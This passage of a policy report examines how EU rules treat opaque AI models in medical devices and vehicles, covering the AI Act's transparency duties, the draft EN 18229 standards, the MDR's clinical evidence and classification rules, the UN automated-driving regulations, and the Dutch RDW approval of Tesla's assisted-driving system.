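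*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the legal requirements into a list of checks. One check is whether the system gives understandable explanations of its outputs, using recognised techniques such as feature attribution (which includes SHAP). An X-ray tool with thorough instructions but no such explanations would fail this check, even though Article 13 doesn't mention any technique. The paper also describes Article 13 as helping users, regulators and auditors understand a system's "decision-making logic", but the article itself is about deployers and outputs. If notified bodies adopted checklists like this one, explanation methods could become compulsory in practice without a court endorsing the stricter reading.

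*Complying with the EU AI Act* says that the Act contains no benchmarks, metrics or tests for compliance, which helps explain why researchers write their own checklists. The paper suggests tools that rank the importance of input features as one way to meet Article 13. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the Act's breadth as a central challenge. The same articles apply to many technologies and uses, so a measure that suits one product may be pointless in another. CERRE calls for practical guidance for providers and deployers.

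### Draft standards and guidelines

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in much of the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC have given the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose main project on these articles is EN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". The committee first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1, according to the catalogue entry *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). It has since divided them among three parts, all of which are still drafts.

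| Draft | Subject | Related article | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |

During an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft. The date for Part 1 comes from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1*, which also lists the draft as not harmonised. The dates for Part 3 come from *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN, which published the draft on 7 August.

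Part 2 matters most for the dispute over explanation. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 2's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Because it isn't specific to any sector and will have to suit X-ray software as well as lifts and toys, it is unlikely to include a detailed rule on explaining medical images. Even if the final version required explanations of individual outputs, it would be voluntary, like any harmonised standard.

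Work on logging is further along, probably because it is easier to agree on what a log should contain than on how well a radiologist must understand a neural network. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned publication date of the European version, which will define common requirements for logging and a shared structure for the recorded information.

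A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. So far the Commission has cited only the quality management standard, EN 18286, which it announced on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

The Commission could also clarify the matter. Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but there is no clear sign that it had done so for Articles 11 to 14 by early December 2026. Its draft guidelines from May cover which systems are high-risk, not what explanations the Act requires for them. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced a *Transparency guideline* with use cases and examples, but a notified body in another country doesn't have to follow it.

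In the meantime, standards committees are making many of the decisions about explanation, and their work is hard for outsiders to follow. DIN, for example, charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the draft on human oversight. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters to patients and hospitals because the committees may end up deciding what a radiologist is entitled to know about the X-ray tool.

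## How do the medical device rules treat opaque models?

The EU's medical device rules don't require a model to be explainable. The MDR, which covers most devices, and the IVDR, which covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue, require manufacturers to show with enough clinical evidence that a product is safe and performs as they claim. A manufacturer can do this with an opaque model, but several steps are harder because the manufacturer has to find out by testing what could be worked out from the design of a simpler device.

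Both regulations date from 2017 and "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems", as the coordination group of national device authorities and the AI Act's board of member states acknowledge in joint guidance (MDCG, 2025). The regulations are still the main rules for the X-ray tool until August 2028, when the AI Act's duties start to apply to products.

### Intended purpose and risk class

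The X-ray tool's file starts with its intended purpose, which is to move suspicious chest X-rays of adults up the reading queue. The notified body checks the rest of the file against this purpose. The manufacturer has to find out by testing which scanners and patients the tool is suitable for. It knows what it wanted the network to detect, but the network may also have learned to respond to something else, such as the look of images from portable scanners. A thermometer's maker, by contrast, knows what the sensor responds to, so it can say with some confidence where the thermometer will work.

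The intended purpose also determines the risk class. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to revise both regulations, describes the MDR's four classes as running from class I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to class III (high risk). Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR deals with software:

| What the software does | Class |
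|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Monitors bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

Read literally, Rule 11 could put the X-ray tool in class III, because a late cancer diagnosis can be fatal. The coordination group's guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, is less strict because it also takes into account how much a decision depends on the software. Triage software is usually in a lower class than software that makes the diagnosis, so the tool would probably be in class IIa or IIb.

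Opacity doesn't affect a device's class under Rule 11, so a simple points formula would be in the same class as a neural network with the same purpose. MDCG explains that high-risk status under the AI Act doesn't raise a device's class either.

Rule 11 still matters for the AI Act because the Act's high-risk duties depend on a notified body being involved. The German digital industry association Bitkom complains in *Medical Device Regulation MDR IVDR* that the rule often puts even low-risk software in too high a class. If legislators relaxed the rule so far that a triage tool fell into class I, the tool would no longer face independent assessment or the AI Act's high-risk duties.

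The MDR lets hospitals make devices, including software, for their own use under certain conditions, normally without review by a notified body. The MDCG does not count these devices as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Radiologists could therefore work with a network built in-house that is just as opaque as a commercial tool, without the information that the Act will require for the commercial tool.

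### Risk reduction and software design

Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. They must first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide warnings and, where appropriate, training. For the X-ray tool, a safe design could include a maximum waiting time for every scan, and a protective measure could be an alert when an image comes from a scanner the tool has not been tested on. Putting safe design first also supports the use of interpretable models, as Article 9 of the AI Act does.

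The manufacturer has to identify risks before reducing them. An engineer can do this for an infusion pump by listing its parts and estimating how each might fail and how often. With the X-ray tool, the engineer can list harmful outcomes, such as a cancer left at the bottom of the queue, but can't trace them to a faulty part of the network. The engineer has to estimate how often those outcomes occur from test results, and the file may omit a cause that never came up in testing.

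Section 17 of Annex I requires software to be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". Repeatability is easy to show for a network with fixed parameters, which gives the same image the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Reliability is harder to show because the network may give two almost identical images very different scores, and nobody can rule this out by reading the parameters.

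Section 17 also requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation. In ordinary software, an engineer can connect each requirement to the code that fulfils it and test that code. The X-ray tool's manufacturer can do this for the code that opens image files and rearranges the queue. But no part of the network corresponds to a requirement like "find nodules behind the heart", so the manufacturer has to test the network as a whole.

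### Clinical evidence

Article 61 of the MDR requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers and assesses clinical data on the device. The manufacturer must specify and justify how much evidence is needed. Another guidance document from the coordination group, MDCG 2020-1, divides the evidence for software into three parts.

The first is a valid clinical association, meaning that the software's output is linked to the medical condition. For a points formula based on nodule size, the manufacturer could cite studies linking nodule size to cancer. Those studies would support the neural network less strongly, because nobody knows how much its score depends on nodules. The manufacturer can use its own data to show that high scores are associated with cancer, but in some hospitals a network that had learned to recognise portable scanners might also pass this test.

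The second part is technical performance, which means the software reliably produces the intended output from its input. For the X-ray tool, this includes tests with blurred images, different scanners and unusual file formats. Engineers have to test an opaque model under a wider range of conditions because they can't use its inner workings to predict the likely problems.

The third part, clinical performance, is whether the output is clinically relevant when people use the software as intended. Typical measures are the share of cancers the tool flags and the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 360 of 400 test X-rays showing lung cancer. The estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%. If only 40 of those X-rays came from portable scanners and the tool flagged 36, the estimate for portable scanners is also 90%, but the interval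 is about 77% to 96%. The manufacturer can't use the overall result to narrow this interval, because it doesn't know whether the network treats images from portable scanners like the others.

MDCG expects test data to reflect the patients' age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition, as well as the setting and the equipment. It also expects manufacturers to identify groups for which the model may perform worse. These expectations apply to any model, but an opaque one needs more data to meet them, since the manufacturer can't argue from the design that a result for one group should hold for another.

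None of these three parts requires an explanation of individual scores. The IVDR, which covers products such as software that grades tumours on tissue slides, has a similar structure. Its three parts are scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance.

The evidence also limits what the manufacturer can claim. With results like those of the English trial, it could claim faster reading of suspicious scans but would struggle to defend a claim that patients are diagnosed sooner.

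### Instructions and residual risks

Some risks remain after the manufacturer has done what it can to reduce them. Section 23 of Annex I requires the instructions to state these residual risks, along with the device's intended purpose and performance and what users need to know to use it properly.

Much of this overlaps with Article 13 of the AI Act, but section 23 does not cover features that help explain an output or how to interpret one. *Simplification or Back to Square One*, a blog post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that instructions written for the MDR usually include little on uncertainty in the algorithm, automation bias or gradual decline in performance. A demanding notified body could ask for warnings about these as residual risks.

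The two laws also address different people. According to MDCG, a "user" under the MDR is the professional or layperson who uses the device, while the AI Act's "deployer" can be an organisation. The radiologist is therefore the user of the X-ray tool and the hospital is its deployer. A manufacturer that writes instructions only for the hospital's IT department could fail to comply with the MDR or to meet the radiologist's needs.

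### After the sale

The MDR requires the manufacturer to keep collecting data on the tool's performance and to use these data to update the clinical evaluation. The manufacturer must also report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them.

Suppose an AI tool that prioritises scans gives a low score to one showing advanced cancer, and the scan waits three weeks before a radiologist reads it. A tool that misses one cancer in ten will regularly make such errors even when it works as tested. The manufacturer can rerun the image and confirm the low score, but it can't easily tell whether this was an ordinary miss or the first sign of a systematic fault. It would need many similar cases to distinguish the two, and hospitals may not notice or report them.

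The fault is also hard to repair. The usual remedy is to retrain the network, which can change every parameter, so the manufacturer then has to check that the new version doesn't make mistakes that the old one avoided.

The joint guidance allows some planned retraining. According to Hogan Lovells' *MDCG published new guidance on the interplay between the MDR & IVDR*, a change does not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act if the manufacturer specified it in advance and the initial assessment covered it. The X-ray tool's yearly retraining could qualify. Nobody can compare two versions by reading their parameters, so the manufacturer would have to define the permitted change through test results, for example by ruling out any new version that finds fewer cancers in a listed group of patients.

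### What notified bodies check

A notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management system, but it doesn't necessarily read the technical documentation for every product. According to MDCG, before issuing a certificate it must assess at least one representative device for each category in class IIa and for each generic device group in class IIb. If the X-ray tool's manufacturer sells several similar products, the notified body might assess one of those instead.

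The same sampling rules will apply to the documentation that the AI Act requires. Sampling could work less well for opaque models, because two networks built by the same team may have learned quite different shortcuts, whereas two syringes from the same factory probably have similar faults. Good documentation for a network that detects fractures is therefore weak evidence about one that sorts chest X-rays.

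The notified bodies have tried to make their questions about AI more consistent. In November 2024, their European association Team-NB published a questionnaire on AI in medical devices, based on one from its German counterpart. It covers the whole development process, including how manufacturers collect and label data, train and evaluate models, and monitor the finished product. The notified bodies don't consider a device certifiable if it keeps learning during use, unless the manufacturer ensures that it stays within validated limits.

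In its evaluation of the MDR and IVDR, the European Commission found that notified bodies differ in how they assess clinical evidence and carry out conformity assessments. It counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. One notified body may therefore question the manufacturer of an opaque model more closely than another would.

### What the joint guidance says about explanation

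MDCG goes further than the wording of the laws. It describes transparency and explainability as "binding obligations" for high-risk medical AI, and says that manufacturers must enable deployers to understand "the logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI. The means it lists include interpretation tools and user interfaces that make outputs meaningful.

A notified body could take this to mean that the X-ray tool must explain its scores. But the guidance is not legally binding, and the articles it cites for the supposed obligation don't require explanations of individual outputs. It also uses "transparency" and "explainability" almost interchangeably and gives no measure of either. Clear information about how the tool works in general, its error rates and its limits would fit much of the guidance.

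The guidance is more useful on human oversight, which it treats as a way of controlling risk. Manufacturers should follow the MDR's usual order, with safe design first, then protective measures, then information. The guidance also covers cases where oversight can be dangerous. For example, the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person intervene during a critical part of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. An explanation displayed then would be of little use to the surgeon, though it might help before or after the operation.

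According to MDCG, the AI Act also adds a duty to validate high-risk medical AI for transparency and human oversight. This suggests the X-ray tool's manufacturer should test whether radiologists understand the score and can correct the queue, rather than only describe these features in the file.

### The proposal to move devices to Section B

All of this assumes that medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. But on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR that would move both regulations to Section B, which already covers cars.

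Most of the revision does not concern AI. It followed an evaluation which found that the current rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year for the whole package, not just the AI provisions.

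The proposal conflicted with the Digital Omnibus, another Commission plan from late 2025. As the Petrie-Flom Center points out, the Commission's digital department wanted to keep medical AI under the high-risk rules and make compliance easier, while its health department wanted to remove it from those rules. Under the health department's plan, the Commission could later restore some requirements through delegated or implementing acts, but it had not proposed any such acts.

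In March 2026, during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, two European Parliament committees backed amendments to move the products in Section A, including medical devices, to Section B, and the Parliament took up the idea of building AI requirements into the product laws. The Council wanted medical devices to stay in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by the medical technology industry's trade association, reports that the Council's position prevailed in the deal of 7 May. The deal exempted industrial AI, after pressure from Germany, but not medical devices. MedTech Europe then sought the same result through the device revision.

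The Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing organisations, reacted the same day by criticising exemptions from the AI Act. The committee therefore seems to have kept the move to Section B in some form. Medical devices still stay in Section A unless the Parliament and the Council agree otherwise.

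### Which duties would disappear

Moving devices to Section B would leave the X-ray tool classed as high-risk but remove most of the resulting duties. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) proposes an amendment to restore some of them. It would give the Commission twelve months from the revision's entry into force to add the relevant requirements from Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) to Annex I of the MDR. The table compares the duties most relevant to explanation.

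| Subject | The MDR today | What the AI Act adds | Within the scope of MedTech Europe's amendment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | How the device works, with evidence that the software has passed its tests | General logic of the algorithms, main design choices and what the system optimises | Yes |
| Records | An identifier for tracing the device | Automatic logs of the system's operation | Yes |
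| Interpreting outputs | Performance, limits and residual risks in the instructions | A design transparent enough for deployers to interpret outputs, and a description of any feature that helps to explain them | Yes |
| Human oversight | Reducing the risk of user errors | Enabling supervisors to notice problems, resist automation bias and override outputs | Yes |
| Duties of hospitals | Few on everyday use | Following the instructions, assigning competent supervisors, monitoring the system and keeping logs | No |

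The amendment would leave out hospitals because their duties are in Article 26, which is in another section of the AI Act. Those duties also wouldn't fit naturally in Annex I of the MDR, which sets requirements for devices.

The wording would also allow weaker versions of the other duties. The Commission would have to reflect only the "relevant" requirements, and do so consistently with the existing requirements in Annex I of the MDR. The amended machinery rules are stricter because they call for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Under MedTech Europe's wording, the Commission might decide that the MDR's rules on instructions already cover most of Article 13, and then radiologists would gain little.

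### Arguments for and against the move

MedTech Europe argues that device law has covered medical software for decades and that the AI Act creates overlaps and friction. It wants one conformity assessment, with the AI requirements inside the MDR and IVDR, and says this would maintain the same safeguards. It also wants incidents involving AI to go to the authorities that already supervise medical devices, which makes sense because AI tools often work with other devices. The German electrical industry association ZVEI (2026) also supports moving the AI requirements into device law, saying this would prevent contradictions with the AI Act.

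The complaint about double assessment is overstated. Under the joint guidance, the MDR already determines the conformity assessment procedure for the X-ray tool. The manufacturer can keep one technical file and add the AI Act's requirements to its existing quality management system. The 2026 amending regulation also lets the Commission limit overlapping duties. The industry's better argument is that extra requirements could again delay useful devices if notified bodies struggle to find staff who can assess neural networks. The European Commission acknowledges that there were very few notified bodies when the MDR and IVDR took effect, which caused bottlenecks, and that the EU had to extend the transition periods repeatedly.

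Health Action International, a health advocacy group, argues in *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026) for keeping devices in Section A. It warns that the replacement rules would depend on future delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of their timing or content. It also argues that traditional product law doesn't properly deal with biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal results for different patients.

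The paper's argument for keeping protections in force immediately is now somewhat weaker, because the 2026 amending regulation postponed the duties for medical devices to August 2028 anyway. Timing is still a concern, because even the twelve-month deadline in MedTech Europe's amendment would fall in mid-2028 if the device revision entered into force in mid-2027, and the Commission missed its deadline for the AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems. Without a deadline, medical devices could end up like cars, which have been in Section B from the start and still have no date for their AI requirements.

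The testing organisations have also opposed the move. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), TÜV-Verband warned against using the device reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act. After the committee's vote, it said that the exemptions, together with fewer independent checks, could create new risks for patients. Neither TÜV-Verband nor MedTech Europe is a neutral judge of how much testing is enough, because several TÜV-Verband members earn money from assessing devices and MedTech Europe's members would save money if there were fewer assessments.

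A single set of rules in the MDR could work well if the Commission wrote the AI requirements first and moved devices to Section B only once those requirements applied. The current proposal would move the devices first. It also doesn't replace the hospital's duties, which Health Action International considers essential because many of the risks arise when clinicians use a device. The X-ray tool's manufacturer can recommend a daily check of low-scoring scans, but it can't make a hospital assign a radiologist to do it.

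## How do the vehicle rules treat opaque driving systems?

EU vehicle law requires the manufacturer to show that a car behaves safely, using tests, documentation and reports from use on the road, but it doesn't require anyone to explain why the car's software made a particular driving decision. These requirements are the same whether engineers wrote the software rule by rule or trained a single neural network. Cars are in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so vehicle law determines what the manufacturer of a self-driving car has to prove, rather than the Act's duties on transparency and oversight.

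### The layers of vehicle law

Regulation 2018/858 sets out the approval procedure. Regulation 2019/2144, the general safety regulation, lists the safety features that vehicles must have, and one of its articles covers automated vehicles. Neither gives detailed procedures for testing a driving system. Those are in the Commission's implementing rules and in UN regulations, which become compulsory when EU legislation lists them. The rules that apply to a particular car depend on whether a human or the system does the driving.

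| Detailed rules | Kind of system | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (R171) | Driver assistance, which can steer, brake and change lanes | The driver, who must watch the road throughout |
| UN Regulation 157 (R157) | Automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads | The system, until it asks the driver to take over |
| Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in a set area, on a set route or in car parks | The system |
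| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Automated driving systems in general | The system |

The same neural network could fall under any of these rules, because the manufacturer decides what role the driver has. A private car that drives its owner between any two addresses, with nobody supervising, fits none of the three uses in the original text of the Implementing Regulation, which the Commission has since amended.

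The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) treats a safety risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The Commission decided that automated driving systems are too complex for tests alone to show that they meet this standard, so manufacturers must also submit documentation. The regulation treats missed detections as a hazard even when nothing has broken. This suits neural networks, which can make serious mistakes even when every component works as designed.

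The manufacturer has to outline the software architecture, for example in a block diagram. For a car with separate stages, the diagram would show each stage, while for the end-to-end car it would show cameras, one large box and the steering. The manufacturer must also describe the "means by which the realization of ADS [automated driving system] logic is determined". Older UN rules on steering use similar wording for evidence about how engineers developed and checked the software, so a description of the training data, the training method and the tests would probably be enough.

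### A rule about behaviour

R157 shows how precise a rule can be about a car's behaviour without mentioning how its software works. Suppose a car is keeping its lane on a motorway when a slower car cuts in front of it. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car enters the lane, satisfies this condition:

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

TTC is the gap between the cars divided by the closing speed, in seconds, and v is the closing speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to lose a closing speed of v. Dividing that distance by v gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds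 beforehand.

When a rule sets a formula for how a car must respond on a motorway, an examiner can test the car on a track without knowing anything about its neural network. Cities add junctions and pedestrians, and nobody could write a formula for every encounter there. The newer UN rules therefore rely much more on the manufacturer to show that the system is safe.

### The UN rules of June 2026

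On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum in Geneva, WP.29, adopted two closely aligned texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules document website GlobalAutoRegs, reports Japan's representative explaining in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the global text sets no single performance metric.

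The manufacturer first needs an audited safety management system, which covers how it handles safety from design to the end of the vehicle's life. It then tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. A late amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the manufacturer to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. This matters for a network trained on camera images, because it might react to something in a simulated image that never occurs on a real road, or miss something that does occur there.

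The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. One claim might be that the car gives way to cyclists when it turns right. The manufacturer would support this with simulated turns, track tests and road data, and would have to argue that these cover the junctions, weather and cyclists the car will meet. If the system had separate stages, the manufacturer could measure how often the car fails to detect a cyclist, then show that the planner stops for every cyclist detected. It can only test the end-to-end network by checking whether the whole car gives way, which leaves it with less evidence about situations it hasn't tested.

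According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules do not specify how to measure this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a British proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard, either by modelling a reference driver or by assessing behaviour. This flexibility lets the rules cover many designs, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car.

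After the sale, the manufacturer has to monitor the system and report on its safety. The manufacturer can retrain the network, but the network can't simply go on learning in customers' cars. According to a paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate before sending out the update.

### When the UN rules take effect

Neither text applied to cars in the EU in early December 2026. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that WP.29 established the regulation on 24 June with the EU's vote. It doesn't bind carmakers directly, and the parties that voted for it must put it through their own legislative processes.

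UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. This conflicts with UN News, which expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month. The regulation will become compulsory in the EU only if EU legislation lists it.

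The working group that drafted the rules also plans at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Requests for reasons

When a UN working party discussed AI in vehicles in 2022, the French delegation was concerned about transparency and wanted to be able to check that such systems work properly, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, goes further and recommends designing AI systems to explain how they reach specific decisions from specific inputs, so that known risks do not return.

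The vehicle rules don't adopt that recommendation. They require the manufacturer to explain its design, its choice of tests and its reasons for considering the car safe, but not the reasons for each driving decision. That could change if the Commission adds the AI Act's transparency requirement to vehicle law.

Draft guidance on the UN rules comes closest to a duty to explain. Under one proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of a collision during its road tests or the authority's tests and provide an explanation. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show that it had dealt with the causes before approval.

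It is unclear how deep such an explanation must go. Suppose the end-to-end car hits a barrier at sunset. The engineers suspect glare, reproduce the mistake with similar images, retrain the network on more of them and show that the new version no longer makes the mistake. They could reasonably call glare the root cause, though they still wouldn't know how the old network turned those images into a steering command. This kind of explanation is useful because the engineers have tested it, but the new network may fail in other light, and only further tests would show that.

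The guidance creates no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a later proposal for its introduction, which would state that the guidance neither adds nor limits requirements and that its examples are not compulsory. An authority could therefore demand a more detailed explanation in one safety case and accept a simpler one in another.

### What the recorders store

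The general safety regulation requires new cars to have an event data recorder. The recorder stores the car's speed, braking, position and tilt, and whether safety systems were active, from shortly before a crash until just after it. The data are anonymous, and authorities may use them only for accident research and analysis.

R157 requires a second recorder for automated driving. It records the event, date and time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious failure. These records can show whether the driver or the system was in control. The new UN rules also require a data storage system for automated driving, but the working group has already listed this requirement among those to improve, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

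Suppose the end-to-end car is driving itself when it hits a cyclist. The crash recorder might show that the car was travelling at 48 km/h and braked 0.4 seconds before the impact. The second recorder might show that the system had been active for twenty minutes without prompting the driver to take over. An investigator could conclude that the system was in charge and braked too late. But the investigator could not tell from these records whether the network failed to register the cyclist, or registered the cyclist and steered as if the road would be clear in time.

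Neither recorder has to keep the camera images that the network received. The manufacturer of a car with separate stages could choose to store the car's list of detected objects. The end-to-end car's manufacturer could save the images and the exact software version. Investigators could then run the network again and test whether it would have braked earlier without, say, a shadow on the road. This test would show which parts of the image mattered, but not every step from image to command.

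### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Tesla's driver assistance system is the most prominent real counterpart of the invented car. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised until this autumn and now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. It uses eight cameras and a neural network trained to imitate good human driving. It can change lanes, make turns and drive through roundabouts. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road, and they remain legally responsible.

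The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026. Because the system doesn't fully comply with R171, the approval relies partly on Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, an exemption for new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility and provide test results showing at least an equivalent level of safety. Such an approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it, but other member states may recognise it. RDW points out that Ford used the same article for hands-off motorway driving.

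Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on which the company presents its evidence, argues that its network chooses a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation and is therefore incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla asked for permission to do five things that R171 doesn't allow:

- start manoeuvres such as lane changes on motorways, without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor them
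- do the same on other roads
- start manoeuvres even when the system has detected an inattentive driver or is issuing a warning
- take bends with more sideways acceleration
- exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep up with traffic.

Tesla's use of neural networks is a weaker argument for an exemption than the company suggests. R171 limits what the car may do, regardless of how its software works, and a manufacturer can put fixed limits around a network's output. Tesla has since done something similar by capping how far the car may exceed the speed limit. A better reason for an exemption would be that some of R171's restrictions make the car less safe, but Tesla would have to show this with safety evidence, not by pointing to the type of software.

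### Tesla's evidence and RDW's tests

Tesla's evidence consists largely of statistics from North America. Cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy, so Tesla describes the results as associations and not as proof that the system prevents crashes.

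Tesla ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test involved a feature such as a crossing or a traffic light. Tesla reports no safety-critical events. The car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. An authority can see from these numbers how often the car fails, but the summary doesn't explain what went wrong at those roundabouts.

For the request about inattentive drivers, Tesla cites 513 million lane changes in North America. The driver had received an attention warning in the previous seven seconds in only 2.5% of them, but that is still about 13 million lane changes in which the driver, who is meant to catch the network's mistakes, may not have been watching.

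RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's figures alone. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June, describes more than 1,000 test runs that RDW did itself. These took over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it. It checked how Tesla collected the data, and its own experts reviewed the statistical analysis.

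RDW's claim about the system's safety became more modest. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it strictly monitors the driver. By June it said the system was "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires.

The comparison also depended on who supervised the test cars. Tesla says that an engineering fleet did the European driving in its own evidence. Professional test drivers probably watch the road more carefully than ordinary owners, so data from owners are important. According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging, but it averages only about 600 kilometres per car, which gives drivers little time to become complacent, and RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report every month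 instead of every year.

### Objections to the approval

The most persistent critic is the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels. Six days after the approval, it sent RDW nine questions (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked for evidence of safety benefits beyond those of automatic emergency braking and other compulsory systems, a description of the driver monitoring, and details of testing at night and in other countries. None was about why the network makes particular decisions.

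Most of the opacity in this dispute is thus secrecy in Jenna Burrell's sense, and RDW could reduce it without solving how to interpret neural networks. RDW replies that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, so it can't always disclose the substance of an assessment. That is a fair reason to withhold design details, but a less convincing one for withholding test methods and overall failure rates. Another authority or an outside researcher would need those methods and rates to judge whether "at least as safe" is correct.

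Tesla's use of statistics has made the secrecy harder to defend. A Reuters investigation, published in The Star as *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), found that the company had given regulators misleading safety figures. RDW answered that it does not base decisions on marketing claims or external statistics, but did not say whether it had assessed Tesla's American figures.

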